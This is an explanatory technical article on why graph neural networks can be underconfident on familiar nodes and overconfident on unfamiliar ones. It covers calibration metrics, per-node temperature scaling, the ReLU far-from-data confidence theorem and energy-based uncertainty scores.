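# Why graph neural networks are overconfident on unfamiliar nodes, and what their confidence scores miss

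## Node classification and what a confidence score claims

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, as its input. One of its most common uses is node classification, which assigns each node to one class from a fixed list, such as the subject of a paper in a citation network or the type of an account in a social network. The network outputs a probability with each label, which users tend to read as a measure of how far to trust the label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in passing in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks* that this probability is often too low on familiar data. On nodes unlike the training data, it can stay high even when the labels are wrong. The reasons lie partly in how the network computes the probability and partly in what people expect of it.

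### How a graph network labels a node

An attributed graph consists of an adjacency matrix A and a feature matrix X. A has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. X has one row of numbers per node. In Cora, a small citation network used in many experiments, the 2,708 nodes are papers, the 5,429 edges are citations, and each feature row has 1,433 entries describing the words in a paper. Every paper belongs to one of seven subjects.

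Labels are usually scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a network on 20 labelled papers per subject, 140 in all, to label the rest. The task is semi-supervised because training also uses the features and edges of the unlabelled nodes. The loss, which training reduces, covers only the labelled nodes. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class, summed over the 140 papers.

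What sets a GNN apart from an ordinary classifier is message passing, the step that updates each node's representation from its own and its neighbours' representations. In the simplest version the update is an average. Let hᵢ be the representation of node i (at the start, its feature row), let dᵢ be its number of neighbours plus one for the node itself, and let the sum run over the node and its neighbours:

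hᵢ′ = σ( (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ hⱼ W )

Here W is a matrix of trained weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, use this form as one of their variants. Some theoretical work drops the node itself from the average; Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, does so to get closed formulas. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling differs only in the weighting:

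hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼ W / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

or, for all nodes at once, H′ = σ( D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) H W ), where I links each node to itself and D is the diagonal matrix of the counts dᵢ. The normalisation is symmetric because an edge carries the same weight in both directions. Take a paper with three citation links, so that dᵢ = 4. Under the plain average it and each of its neighbours count for 0.25. Under the GCN rule the paper still gives itself 0.25, but a neighbour with no other link (dⱼ = 2) counts for about 0.35 and a neighbour with 99 links (dⱼ = 100) for 0.05. The GCN weights need not add up to one.

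A standard GCN stacks two such layers, so a node's output depends on everything within two steps of it. This improves accuracy a great deal when edges mostly join nodes of the same class (homophily). On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network labelled 81.5% of test papers correctly, against 55.1% for a version that did not use the citations. But depending on neighbours also means that a node's predicted probability changes when its neighbours change, even if its own features stay the same.

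### From logits to confidence

The last layer gives each node one unnormalised score per class, its logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The predictive entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ, summarizes all the probabilities. It is 0 when one class has probability 1 and ln K when all K classes are equally likely. With logits 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the confidence is 0.84, and the entropy is 0.52 out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

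The softmax probabilities always add up to one over the training classes, even for an unfamiliar node that belongs to none of them, because there is no "none of these" option. They depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of −7, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities as 3, 1 and 0, so the softmax discards any information that the overall level of the logits held about the node.

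A middling probability can have two quite different origins. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data itself: a paper may truly sit between two subjects, and more training data would not settle it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the process behind the data, and more data should reduce it. The usual way to separate them needs more than one probability vector per node, for instance from several networks trained separately. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, give the standard decomposition:

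- total uncertainty = the entropy of the average probability vector
- aleatoric uncertainty = the average of the separate entropies
- epistemic uncertainty = total minus aleatoric

Suppose two networks both output (0.5, 0.5). The total uncertainty, which is the entropy of their average output, is ln 2, or about 0.69, and all of it is aleatoric. If one network instead outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average and the total uncertainty are the same, but each network's own output has zero entropy, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

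A single network has no disagreement to measure, so the formula puts epistemic uncertainty at zero for every node, however unfamiliar. Researchers disagree about what to call the entropy that remains. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, use it as their aleatoric measure, whereas Wang and colleagues class both entropy and confidence as total uncertainty because lack of knowledge affects them too. The second description seems safer. Under either description, a confidence of 0.5 does not show whether the paper is ambiguous or just unlike anything in the training data.

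### What can differ from the training data

*What Information Matters?* (2026) defines unfamiliar nodes by distribution shift, which is a change in either the distribution of inputs, P(X, A), or the rule that links inputs to labels, P(y | X, A). This definition is too coarse to predict how a GNN will behave. Features and edges enter the computation at different points, so it is more useful to ask what has changed.

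**Node features.** Fuchsgruber and colleagues pick nodes at random and replace their features with noise at several strengths. The mildest noise includes each word with probability equal to its frequency in the dataset, and a stronger one includes each word with probability one half. The strongest draws values from a normal distribution, so the network receives fractions and negative numbers although it was trained on word indicators. The nodes keep their true labels, so a prediction can still be right if the neighbours carry enough information. Message passing also spreads the noise to neighbours whose own features are intact.

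**Edges.** A node may be unfamiliar because it has far fewer links than the training nodes had, or because it links to the wrong nodes. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) produces unfamiliar nodes by generating new connections from a stochastic block model, a random graph model in which the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on the groups they belong to. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also treat poorly connected nodes, those with low PageRank, as unfamiliar.

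**The class mix of a node's neighbourhood** can change, with more neighbours coming from other classes, while the node's features and number of edges stay the same. Fuchsgruber and colleagues train only on nodes with high homophily and test on those with the lowest. For these low-homophily nodes, the average over neighbours points to classes other than the node's own.

**The set of classes.** In a left-out-class test, a model is trained without some classes and then tested on nodes that belong to them. This resembles what happens when a new type of user joins a social network. Every prediction for these nodes is wrong because the model can only choose among the classes it was trained on.

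Real shifts mix these. The *Doubly-Spectral* benchmarks include a citation graph with training papers up to 2015 and test papers from 2018 to 2020. Vocabulary, citation habits and the popularity of subjects could all change at once over that time. A shift can also occur within a single graph. In *Shift-Robust GNNs*, Zhu, Ponomareva and colleagues (2021) point out that people rarely choose nodes for labelling at random. Analysts looking for spam, for example, label the accounts that look suspicious, because a random sample would contain hardly any spam. Zhu and colleagues measure the resulting shift as a distance between the last-layer representations of the labelled nodes and those of the whole graph. They drew 100 biased training sets on each of three benchmarks, and the GCN's performance fell as that distance grew.

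### Whether the strange nodes were there all along

GNNs are tested in two ways, and results from one do not necessarily hold for the other. In a transductive test, the whole graph is present during training, including the test nodes with their features and edges, and only the test labels are hidden. Kipf and Welling used this kind of test. In an inductive test, the trained network is applied to nodes that were absent from training. Hamilton and colleagues tested on later Reddit posts and on entire protein graphs left out of training. The difference is more in the test than in the network, since the weight matrix W does not depend on which nodes the graph contains.

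This distinction is important for unfamiliar nodes. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) and *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) both run the left-out-class test transductively on a single graph, masking the labels of the left-out classes but keeping their nodes in place. Message passing then mixes these nodes' features into the representations of labelled neighbours, and the model trains on those representations, so only the nodes' classes are new to it at test time. Fuchsgruber and colleagues call this an information leak and remove the unfamiliar nodes and all their edges until testing.

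Their version is closer to what happens when a new kind of account appears after deployment. But when the unfamiliar nodes return, some familiar nodes gain neighbours they did not have before, so the familiar side of the comparison also changes a little.

### Three jobs for one number

A payments firm might run a GNN over its accounts to find fraud. Estimating the cost of acting on the labels automatically requires each probability to match the real chance that the label is right. Choosing 200 accounts for an analyst to check requires only that likely errors have the lowest confidence. Catching a kind of fraud that did not exist when the labels were made requires low confidence on unfamiliar accounts. These tasks are called calibration, error ranking and novelty detection, and a score can do one of them perfectly while failing at another.

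For calibration, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard reading: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights the gaps by bin size:

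ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Both quantities depend on the population of nodes, so a network that is perfectly calibrated on familiar nodes may not stay calibrated when the population also includes unfamiliar ones.

Both ranking tasks use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For novelty, it is the probability that a random unfamiliar node gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means unfamiliar nodes tend to get lower uncertainty scores than familiar ones. For error ranking, the AUROC compares wrong predictions with right ones in the same way.

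Now suppose a model labels 900 familiar nodes with confidence 0.9 and gets 90% of them right, and labels 100 nodes of a new class with confidence 0.7 and necessarily gets them all wrong. Confidence matches accuracy in the familiar bin. In the other bin the gap is 0.7, and the bin holds a tenth of the nodes, so the ECE is 0.07. Every new node ranks below every familiar one, so the score detects novelty perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But a confidence of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of being right, and here every such prediction is wrong. The low ECE largely hides this error. The score is less good at separating wrong predictions from right ones. Of the 190 wrong predictions, 100 rank below all the right ones and 90 tie with them, which gives an AUROC of (100 + 45)/190, or 0.76.

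If the predictions stay the same but all 1,000 nodes instead get a confidence of 0.81, the overall accuracy, the ECE drops to 0. But the score can no longer rank the nodes, because they all tie, and both AUROCs are 0.5.

A node can also be unfamiliar without being more likely to be misclassified. Suppose the 100 unfamiliar nodes have scrambled features rather than a new class, and the network still labels 90% of them correctly by using their neighbours. A confidence of 0.9 on every node is then perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but it can't distinguish the scrambled nodes from the rest. Lowering their confidence to 0.7 would raise the novelty AUROC from 0.5 to 1 but also raise the ECE from 0 to 0.02, so a single score can't both be calibrated and detect unfamiliar nodes here.

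A fix for one job may therefore leave the others unchanged. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number. In a two-class problem, this changes the confidences but not their order, so it can change the ECE but not either AUROC. Under shift, it may not improve the ECE.

AUROC does not reflect how rare unfamiliar nodes are. Suppose a threshold catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. If 100 of 1,000 nodes are unfamiliar, the threshold flags 170 nodes, of which 80 are unfamiliar. If only 10 of 1,000 are unfamiliar, it flags 107 nodes, of which 8 are unfamiliar, but the AUROC is the same.

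On real graphs, too, the best score for finding misclassified nodes may not be the best for finding unfamiliar ones. Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that aleatoric scores were better than epistemic ones at picking out misclassified nodes, although an epistemic score of their own design had the best average rank at detecting unfamiliar nodes. But epistemic uncertainty is not always the best way to detect unfamiliar nodes. In left-out-class tests on PubMed, another citation network, Meneghini and colleagues compared models that output a whole distribution over probability vectors. For one of these, CUQ-GCN, total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.717 and epistemic uncertainty only 0.591. For another, GPN, epistemic uncertainty did better, at 0.769 against 0.730 for total uncertainty. *Credal Graph Neural Networks* likewise reports that the best type of uncertainty depends heavily on the dataset.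 Meneghini and colleagues conclude that success at flagging unfamiliar nodes does not show that a score measures lack of knowledge. Showing that would require checking that the score shrinks as more data from the same source comes in, which novelty tests don't do.

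## Confidence on familiar graphs is often too low

Graph networks tested on the kind of data they trained on are usually less confident than their accuracy justifies, whereas image classifiers tend to be overconfident. Among the nodes such a network labels with confidence 0.6, clearly more than 60% are correct. The ECE alone doesn't show this because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

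### Early measurements

Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, ran the first calibration tests on GNNs. They trained a GCN, a GIN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Their graphs included the citation networks PubMed and CiteSeer and part of the social network Friendster. On PubMed, their best GCN reached 87.7% accuracy with an ECE of 4.1%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.1%. On CiteSeer, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 23.5% to 5.2%.

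Friendster was much harder. Guessing among its four classes gives 25% accuracy, and the GCN reached 35.1%. Its ECE was 4.4%, about as low as on PubMed, because most of its predictions were close to random and had correspondingly low confidence. When Teixeira and colleagues kept only the rarer predictions with confidence above one half, they found overconfidence, with an ECE of 17.2% before temperature scaling and 17.1% after. For the GAT, temperature scaling lowered the overall ECE from 6.5% to 3.6% but slightly raised the ECE of the confident predictions, from 35.5% to 36.5%. The single temperature is chosen using the average loss over all nodes, so it mostly suits the majority.

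The same experiment contains an early case of distribution shift. One Friendster class holds 60% of the nodes and another less than 1%, so Teixeira and colleagues weighted both the training loss and the test nodes to make all classes count equally. On the unweighted test nodes, the GCN's ECE was 11.0% instead of 4.4%. This change in class mix raised ECE by far more than temperature scaling lowered it.

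Two years later, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration* that the error was usually underconfidence. They trained GCNs and GATs on four citation networks with 20, 40 or 60 labelled nodes per class. On all four graphs, accuracy was higher than confidence in most of the 20 confidence bins. With 20 labels per class on Cora, the GCN had an ECE of 13.5%, which fell to 9.4% with 60 labels. On CoraFull, a larger citation network with 70 classes, the ECE instead rose from 19.9% to 23.4%.

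Their remedy, CaGCN, is a second GCN that uses the first one's logits to set a separate temperature for each node, because two nodes with identical logits may need different confidence scores if only one resembles its neighbours. CaGCN reduced the ECE on Cora to 4.0%, but a single temperature for all nodes already reduced it to 4.9%. Most of the error was general underconfidence, which *Be Confident!* concedes it does little to explain.

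### What holds confidence down

One possible cause is weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, argue that too much weight decay in the last layer makes a GNN underconfident and that reducing it there helps. In a last layer without a constant term, halving the weights halves all the logits, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to 0.63 while the predicted class stays the same.

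Not all GNNs are underconfident, and the number of layers seems to matter too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Moderate Message Passing Improves Calibration*, attribute the bias to how much information a node gathers from its neighbours, with too little causing underconfidence and too much causing overconfidence. On citation networks with 20 labels per class, they found that a GCN with three layers instead of two was overconfident in some cases. The confidence of two-layer networks also rose as the number of labels per class went from 20 to 60.

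Their explanation is weaker than their observations. They argue that node representations grow more alike as layers are added, that this blurs the boundaries between classes, and that the softmax then concentrates probability on one class. The last step does not follow. If all nodes had the same representation, they would all get the same probabilities, and the training loss would be lowest when those probabilities matched the class frequencies. With balanced classes, confidence would then be very low. Overfitting, which the study also mentions, is a more plausible cause, because a network that already labels its training nodes correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging the logits. The finding about labels doesn't settle the matter either, since accuracy also usually rises with more labels.

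*Moderate Message Passing* adjusts confidence by changing the training targets. Ordinary label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with 1 − ε + ε/K, which discourages extreme probabilities. For underconfident networks, the method makes ε negative. With seven classes and ε = −0.1, the target becomes about 1.09, which pushes the logits further apart. Choosing the sign of ε requires knowing beforehand whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. The method reached an ECE of 3.6% on Cora, compared with 4.0% for CaGCN. However, the figures for the earlier methods match those in *Be Confident!* to four decimals, so those experiments were probably not rerun.

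### Where in the graph the errors sit

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, confirmed the general underconfidence on six of seven graphs. The exception was Coauthor Physics, a network of researchers, where the GCN was well calibrated. An image classifier that they trained for comparison was overconfident. They list five factors that affect calibration. Besides the general underconfidence, these are:

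- the wide spread of predictive entropies across nodes
- distance to the training nodes, with smaller errors on the training nodes themselves and their direct neighbours
- confidence relative to the neighbours, with larger errors on nodes that are less confident than those around them
- agreement with the neighbours, with much smaller errors where most neighbours have the same predicted class

A single node has no calibration error, because its prediction is either right or wrong, so Hsu and colleagues gave each node the gap between average confidence and accuracy in its confidence bin. Two nodes with equal confidence therefore always get the same error. This measure can show that nodes far from the training set tend to have badly calibrated confidence levels, but not that a far node is less reliable than a close one with the same confidence.

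*On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used the true labels to group nodes by the share of their neighbours in the same class. Average confidence rose with that share, but more slowly than accuracy. The network was underconfident overall and on nodes with many same-class neighbours, but overconfident on nodes with few. A single temperature can't correct both groups, because it sharpens all predictions or softens all of them.

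Several later methods set a separate temperature for each node. GATS, by Hsu and colleagues, combines a general offset, the node's confidence relative to its neighbours, and an average over the neighbours that gives more weight to similar ones. It had the lowest ECE in 14 of 16 combinations of graph and architecture. *SimCalib* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds each node's distance to the average representation of every class, and reports an average ECE 10.4% below that of GATS. It also proves, for a simple Gaussian model, that estimating two strongly related nodes together will, with high probability, give a calibration error no larger than estimating one alone. This supports using similar nodes, but does not show how the temperature should change with the neighbourhood.

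### A temperature law for one simple model

Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, derive such a rule. They use a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), a random graph in which a node's class determines both the distribution of its features and the chance of its edges. The GNN has one layer and no nonlinearity. It just averages the features of a node and its neighbours. The symbols are:

- K, the number of classes, all equally common
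- d, the number of neighbours, which the derivation fixes at its average value for every node
- h, the node's homophily, the share of its neighbours in its own class, with the remaining neighbours spread evenly over the other classes
- σ², the variance of the Gaussian noise in each feature around the mean of the node's class
- ρ₀, the distance from each class mean to the overall mean, with all class means equally far from one another

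Measure features from the overall mean, and let m be the mean of the node's own class. The node contributes one copy of m to the sum, and its same-class neighbours contribute hd copies. The remaining (1 − h)d neighbours pull the other way. The K class means add up to zero, so the average mean of the other classes is −m/(K − 1). Adding these up and dividing by the d + 1 nodes gives an expected average of

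m · (1 + d·h̃)/(d + 1), where h̃ = h − (1 − h)/(K − 1) = (Kh − 1)/(K − 1)

The normalised homophily h̃ is 1 when all of a node's neighbours share its class and 0 when their classes are random. Averaging also reduces the noise variance to σ²/(d + 1).

Now give each class a score s that measures how far the averaged features point towards that class's mean. Bayes' rule turns the scores into class probabilities. Because the classes are equally common and the noise is Gaussian, the result is exactly a softmax of s/T, with

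T = σ² / ((1 + d·h̃) ρ₀)

The factors of d + 1 cancel. A high temperature, which lowers confidence, is right when the features are noisy, the classes lie close together, or the neighbours give little support to the node's class.

With K = 5 and d = 10, a node with homophily 0.8 has h̃ = 0.75 and 1 + d·h̃ = 8.5, while a node with homophily 0.3 has h̃ = 0.125 and 1 + d·h̃ = 2.25. The second node needs 8.5/2.25, or about 3.8 times, the temperature of the first. With σ² = ρ₀ = 1, the temperatures are 0.12 and 0.44. If both nodes have identical scores, with the top class 0.5 above the other four, which are tied, the chance that the top class is correct is 0.95 for the first node and only 0.43 for the second.

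At h = 0.2, the neighbours' classes are random, and only the node's own features carry information. Below h = 0.12, the factor 1 + d·h̃ is negative, so when only one neighbour in ten shares the node's class, a high score for a class is evidence against it. Temperature scaling with a positive temperature can't account for this because it never changes the order of the classes.

### How well the law works on real graphs

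The derivation assumes that the homophily is known, which would require the labels the network is meant to predict. Tae and colleagues estimate it with a small second GCN, trained on the labelled nodes to predict the share of same-class nodes among their labelled neighbours. Their method, homophily-aware temperature scaling or HoTS, then sets

Tᵢ = T₀ + β·cᵢ / (|h̃ᵢ| + 0.02)^α

where h̃ᵢ is the estimate and cᵢ increases as the entropy of the node's prediction falls. Held-out labels determine T₀, β and α. When d·h̃ is large, the theoretical law comes close to an exponent α of 1, but noise in the estimate makes a smaller exponent fit better. In simulated graphs the best exponent fell from 1.009 without noise to 0.182 at the highest noise level. The absolute value keeps the temperature positive but departs from the theory. With five classes, a node without any same-class neighbours gets the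 same denominator as one with 40% of them.

Tae and colleagues compared HoTS with eight other calibration methods, using GCNs and GATs on 18 datasets. The average ECE was 11.43% without calibration, 6.04% with a single temperature, 5.37% with HTS (the best competing method), and 4.79% with HoTS. On Reddit, HoTS reduced the GCN's ECE from 6.93% to 1.34%, though a single temperature alone reduced it to 2.34%.

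These figures are stronger evidence for adjusting the temperature per node than for the role of homophily. A version of HoTS that uses only the entropy and ignores the neighbours reached 4.83%, almost the same as the full method. About nine tenths of the average advantage over HTS comes from three web-page graphs with 183 to 251 nodes each, where the ECE is still around 15% after calibration. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (Huang, 2026) later compared HoTS with Huang's own method on seven graphs, using the loss on the test nodes. HoTS was consistently better on Cora and Coauthor CS with a GCN, and consistently worse on several others, including PubMed. Graph structure does help, but modestly. An entropy-based temperature lowered the loss by 0.68% relative to a single temperature, while Huang's method, which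 adds information about neighbours and training labels, lowered it by 1.80%.

The problem may be the estimate of homophily rather than the theory. When Tae and colleagues used the true homophily, its correlation with whether a prediction was correct was 0.38 after they controlled for confidence and number of neighbours. Three other structural measures had correlations between −0.03 and 0.04.

Better calibration also did little to help confidence scores rank correct predictions above errors. Leaving out the least confident 10% of nodes gave an accuracy of 70.01% on the rest with the original confidences and 70.15% with HoTS.

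The law's assumptions leave out much of what happens in real graphs, such as varying numbers of neighbours, unequal classes and several nonlinear layers. The scores s are also not the logits of a trained network, which may be on a different scale. For unfamiliar nodes, the main limitation is that the calibration nodes are a random sample from the same graph as the test nodes. When Tae and colleagues randomly added or removed up to 50% of the edges, the ECE on Cora rose only from 2.27% to 3.03%. But they refitted the temperatures on each altered graph using labels from it, which are usually unavailable when a shift occurs after deployment.

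### How the same network can err both ways

A network can be underconfident on familiar nodes and still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones, because calibration depends on accuracy as much as on confidence. If a network uses a temperature of 0.2 for both nodes in the example above, which is between their correct temperatures, it gives both a confidence of 0.75. That is too low for the node with homophily 0.8, where the correct confidence is 0.95, and too high for the node with homophily 0.3, where it is 0.43.

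If 90% of the familiar nodes with these scores are of the first type, their accuracy is about 0.89, and the network is underconfident by 14 percentage points. If the network is then applied to a population in which only 30% are of the first type, accuracy drops to 0.59 and the network is overconfident by 16 points, even though its weights and confidences are unchanged. The calibration slope, the factor by which a logit must be multiplied to give the true chance of being correct, falls from above 1 to below 1.

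Correcting the underconfidence before the shift makes the overconfidence after it worse, because the underconfidence had offset part of it. A temperature fitted on the familiar nodes would raise the confidence to 0.89, and the gap between confidence and accuracy after the shift would be about 31 points instead of 16.

In this example, confidence does not fall when accuracy does. It can even rise when a node's features are far from anything in the training data.

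## Why confidence rises far from the training features

A classifier's confidence depends on the gaps between its logits, and training controls those gaps only where there is training data. In a network built from ReLUs (rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero), the gaps keep growing along almost any straight line away from the data, so confidence approaches 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ordinary classifiers. The argument also applies to a GNN whose edges stay fixed while its node features change.

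### One affine map per region

A map is affine if it has the form Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and a fixed vector a. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose logits are

z(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

A hidden unit is on when its entry in W₁x + b₁ is positive and off otherwise. A unit that is on passes its entry along unchanged, and a unit that is off outputs zero. For any given pattern of on and off, the ReLU therefore does the same as a diagonal matrix P with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off:

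z(x) = W₂P(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Vx + a, where V = W₂PW₁ and a = W₂Pb₁ + b₂

V and a change only when a unit switches on or off. Inputs that share a pattern of active units form a region with flat sides, because each unit contributes one linear inequality. The region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. N hidden units have at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite. More layers add more factors to the product, but the network is still affine within each region. Hein and colleagues note that the same holds for convolutions, skip connections, and average and max pooling.

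### The last region on a ray

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't leave a region and come back to it later, and because there are finitely many of them, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on a single affine map describes the network. Writing vₖ for row k of that map's matrix V, the gap between the logits of classes k and m is

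zₖ(αx) − zₘ(αx) = α(vₖ − vₘ)·x + (aₖ − aₘ)

The first term grows in proportion to α, while the second stays constant. If k is the class with the largest vₖ·x, its probability is

pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σₘ exp(−α(vₖ − vₘ)·x − (aₖ − aₘ))), summing over all m ≠ k

and every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero.

Hein and colleagues proved this under the condition that V has no two identical rows in any region. For almost every x and every ε > 0, there are a scale α > 0 and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at αx, and this probability tends to 1 as α goes to infinity. The exceptions are the directions in which two classes tie for the steepest logit, which together have zero volume.

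A common network design strictly breaks the condition on V, although Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that does. If a network has more input features than hidden units, and the rows of W₁ are linearly independent, some input directions switch off every hidden unit. V is zero there, so its rows are identical and the logits stay at b₂ however far the input moves. This exception hardly weakens the result. With 64 hidden units and random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, a given direction has a 2^(−64) chance of switching them all off, and the conclusion still holds for rays that end in other regions.

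If a two-class network without constant terms scores one class 0.5 higher than the other at some input, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62. Multiplying that input by ten raises the difference in scores to 5 and the confidence to 0.993. The relative sizes of the features stay the same, so the added confidence comes from scale alone.

Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the slope of every logit, so an input has to move twice as far to reach the same confidence. Underconfidence on familiar nodes also delays saturation, as a high temperature does. Hein and colleagues add that a rule for rejecting uncertain predictions won't catch these inputs, since the output looks certain.

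The network causes the high confidence, not the softmax. Hein and colleagues also analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from every training point, all the bumps are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K.

### What message passing changes

Let S be the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2). Without constant terms, the logits of a two-layer GCN are

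Z = S · ReLU(S X W₁) · W₂

As long as the edges don't change, S is a constant matrix, so multiplying by it is linear. The logits are therefore piecewise affine in the features of all nodes together, and also in the features of one node while the others stay fixed. The ray argument applies to that node and to nodes up to two steps away, because its features also enter their sums.

Averaging slows the rise in confidence but doesn't stop it. Suppose the node in the example is one of ten equally weighted inputs and the other nine contribute a margin of zero. The combined margin is then 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the confidence is 0.51. Scaling the node's features tenfold raises the confidence to 0.62, and scaling them a hundredfold raises it to 0.993. With a weight of one tenth, the node's features must be scaled ten times as much to reach the same confidence.

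The nine neighbours can also push the prediction towards the other class. If each contributes a margin of −0.5, the combined margin starts at −0.4, which gives a confidence of 0.60 in the other class. As the node's features grow, confidence falls to 0.5 at a scale of 9, then rises for the class that the node's own features support, reaching 0.99 at a scale of 100. Confidence can therefore fall under a moderate shift and rise under a larger one.

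The delay depends on how many nodes shift. If all ten inputs grow by the same factor, their average grows by that factor too, and there is no delay. If all ten contribute independent noise with zero mean, averaging reduces the noise's typical size by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, rather than 10. Averaging causes no delay for a node without neighbours. Fuchsgruber and colleagues point out that no fixed number of averaging rounds is enough for shifts of every severity.

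Other designs need separate treatment.

A GIN sums the representations of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, so the delay disappears. A large neighbourhood can enlarge the logits even when every node in it has ordinary features. *Graph Neural Network Generalization with Gaussian Mixture Model Based Augmentation* (2024) shows an extreme case in whole-graph classification, where almost all of a GIN's predictions on the DD dataset have a confidence near 1. Summation may contribute to this, but so could weights that grew during training.

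A graph attention network (GAT) uses a softmax to compute its neighbour weights from the features, so its logits are not piecewise affine. When α is large, the attention scores grow roughly in proportion to it, which usually drives the strange node's weight towards one or zero. If the weight goes to one, the neighbours stop diluting the node's features. A weight that goes to zero shrinks exponentially, faster than the features grow, so the node drops out of the average. Networks often combine several sets of attention weights, and one set that favours the strange node can be enough to saturate the confidence. Under strong feature noise, the energy score of Fuchsgruber and colleagues' GAT still tended to rank noisy nodes as more familiar than clean ones, so attention was not a reliable protection in practice.

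Normalisation can remove the problem of scale. If a network first divides each feature row by its length, x and αx become the same input. Dividing by the sum of the row works equally well for word counts, but not for rows with negative entries, whose sum can be close to zero. Rescaling each hidden representation to a fixed length also limits the logits. Batch normalisation doesn't, because after training it is just another affine map, with a fixed scale and shift.

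The theorem does not apply to **bounded features**. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the logits are bounded too, so confidence has a ceiling below 1. But that ceiling may be very close to 1, as Hein and colleagues found with image classifiers. They scaled up images of random noise until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for ten kinds of photographed objects (CIFAR-10), and 28.1 for house numbers (SVHN). They then moved the scaled images back into the 0-to-1 range, and on every dataset at least 98.7% of them still had a confidence above 95%.

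Smoothed noise images caused much less overconfidence when they weren't scaled up beyond the normal pixel range. Average confidence on them was 0.46 for the digit network and 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 on familiar images. So the theorem correctly describes inputs scaled very far from the training data, but it doesn't imply that every unfamiliar input gets more confidence than a familiar one.

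### Why the energy score inherits the fault

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ(x))

High energy is supposed to indicate that a node is unfamiliar. Logits of 3, 1 and 0 give an energy of −3.17, while logits of −7, −9 and −10 give the same confidence but an energy of 6.83.

Far along a ray, the largest logit dominates the sum, so E(αx) is roughly −α times the largest vₖ·x. If any logit rises, the energy falls without limit, and the node eventually looks more familiar than anything in the training set. Energy does better than confidence only if all the logits fall. The energy then rises, as it should, while confidence still tends to 1 because the logits fall at different speeds.

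Fuchsgruber and colleagues express the problem in terms of probability density. They read exp(−E(x))/Z as the density of inputs at x, where the normaliser Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over the whole feature space. This is a proper density only if Z is finite. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a piecewise affine classifier with C classes and L′ regions that extend to infinity. If the rows of each region's weight matrix point in uniformly distributed directions, then

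Pr(Z < ∞) = (1/2)^(C·L′)

The reasoning is that each logit has an even chance of falling as the input moves outwards through a region. All C logits must fall to keep the integral over that region finite, which has probability (1/2)^C. This must happen in all L′ regions. With seven classes, the chance is 1 in 128 for one unbounded region and less than 1 in 10^21 for ten.

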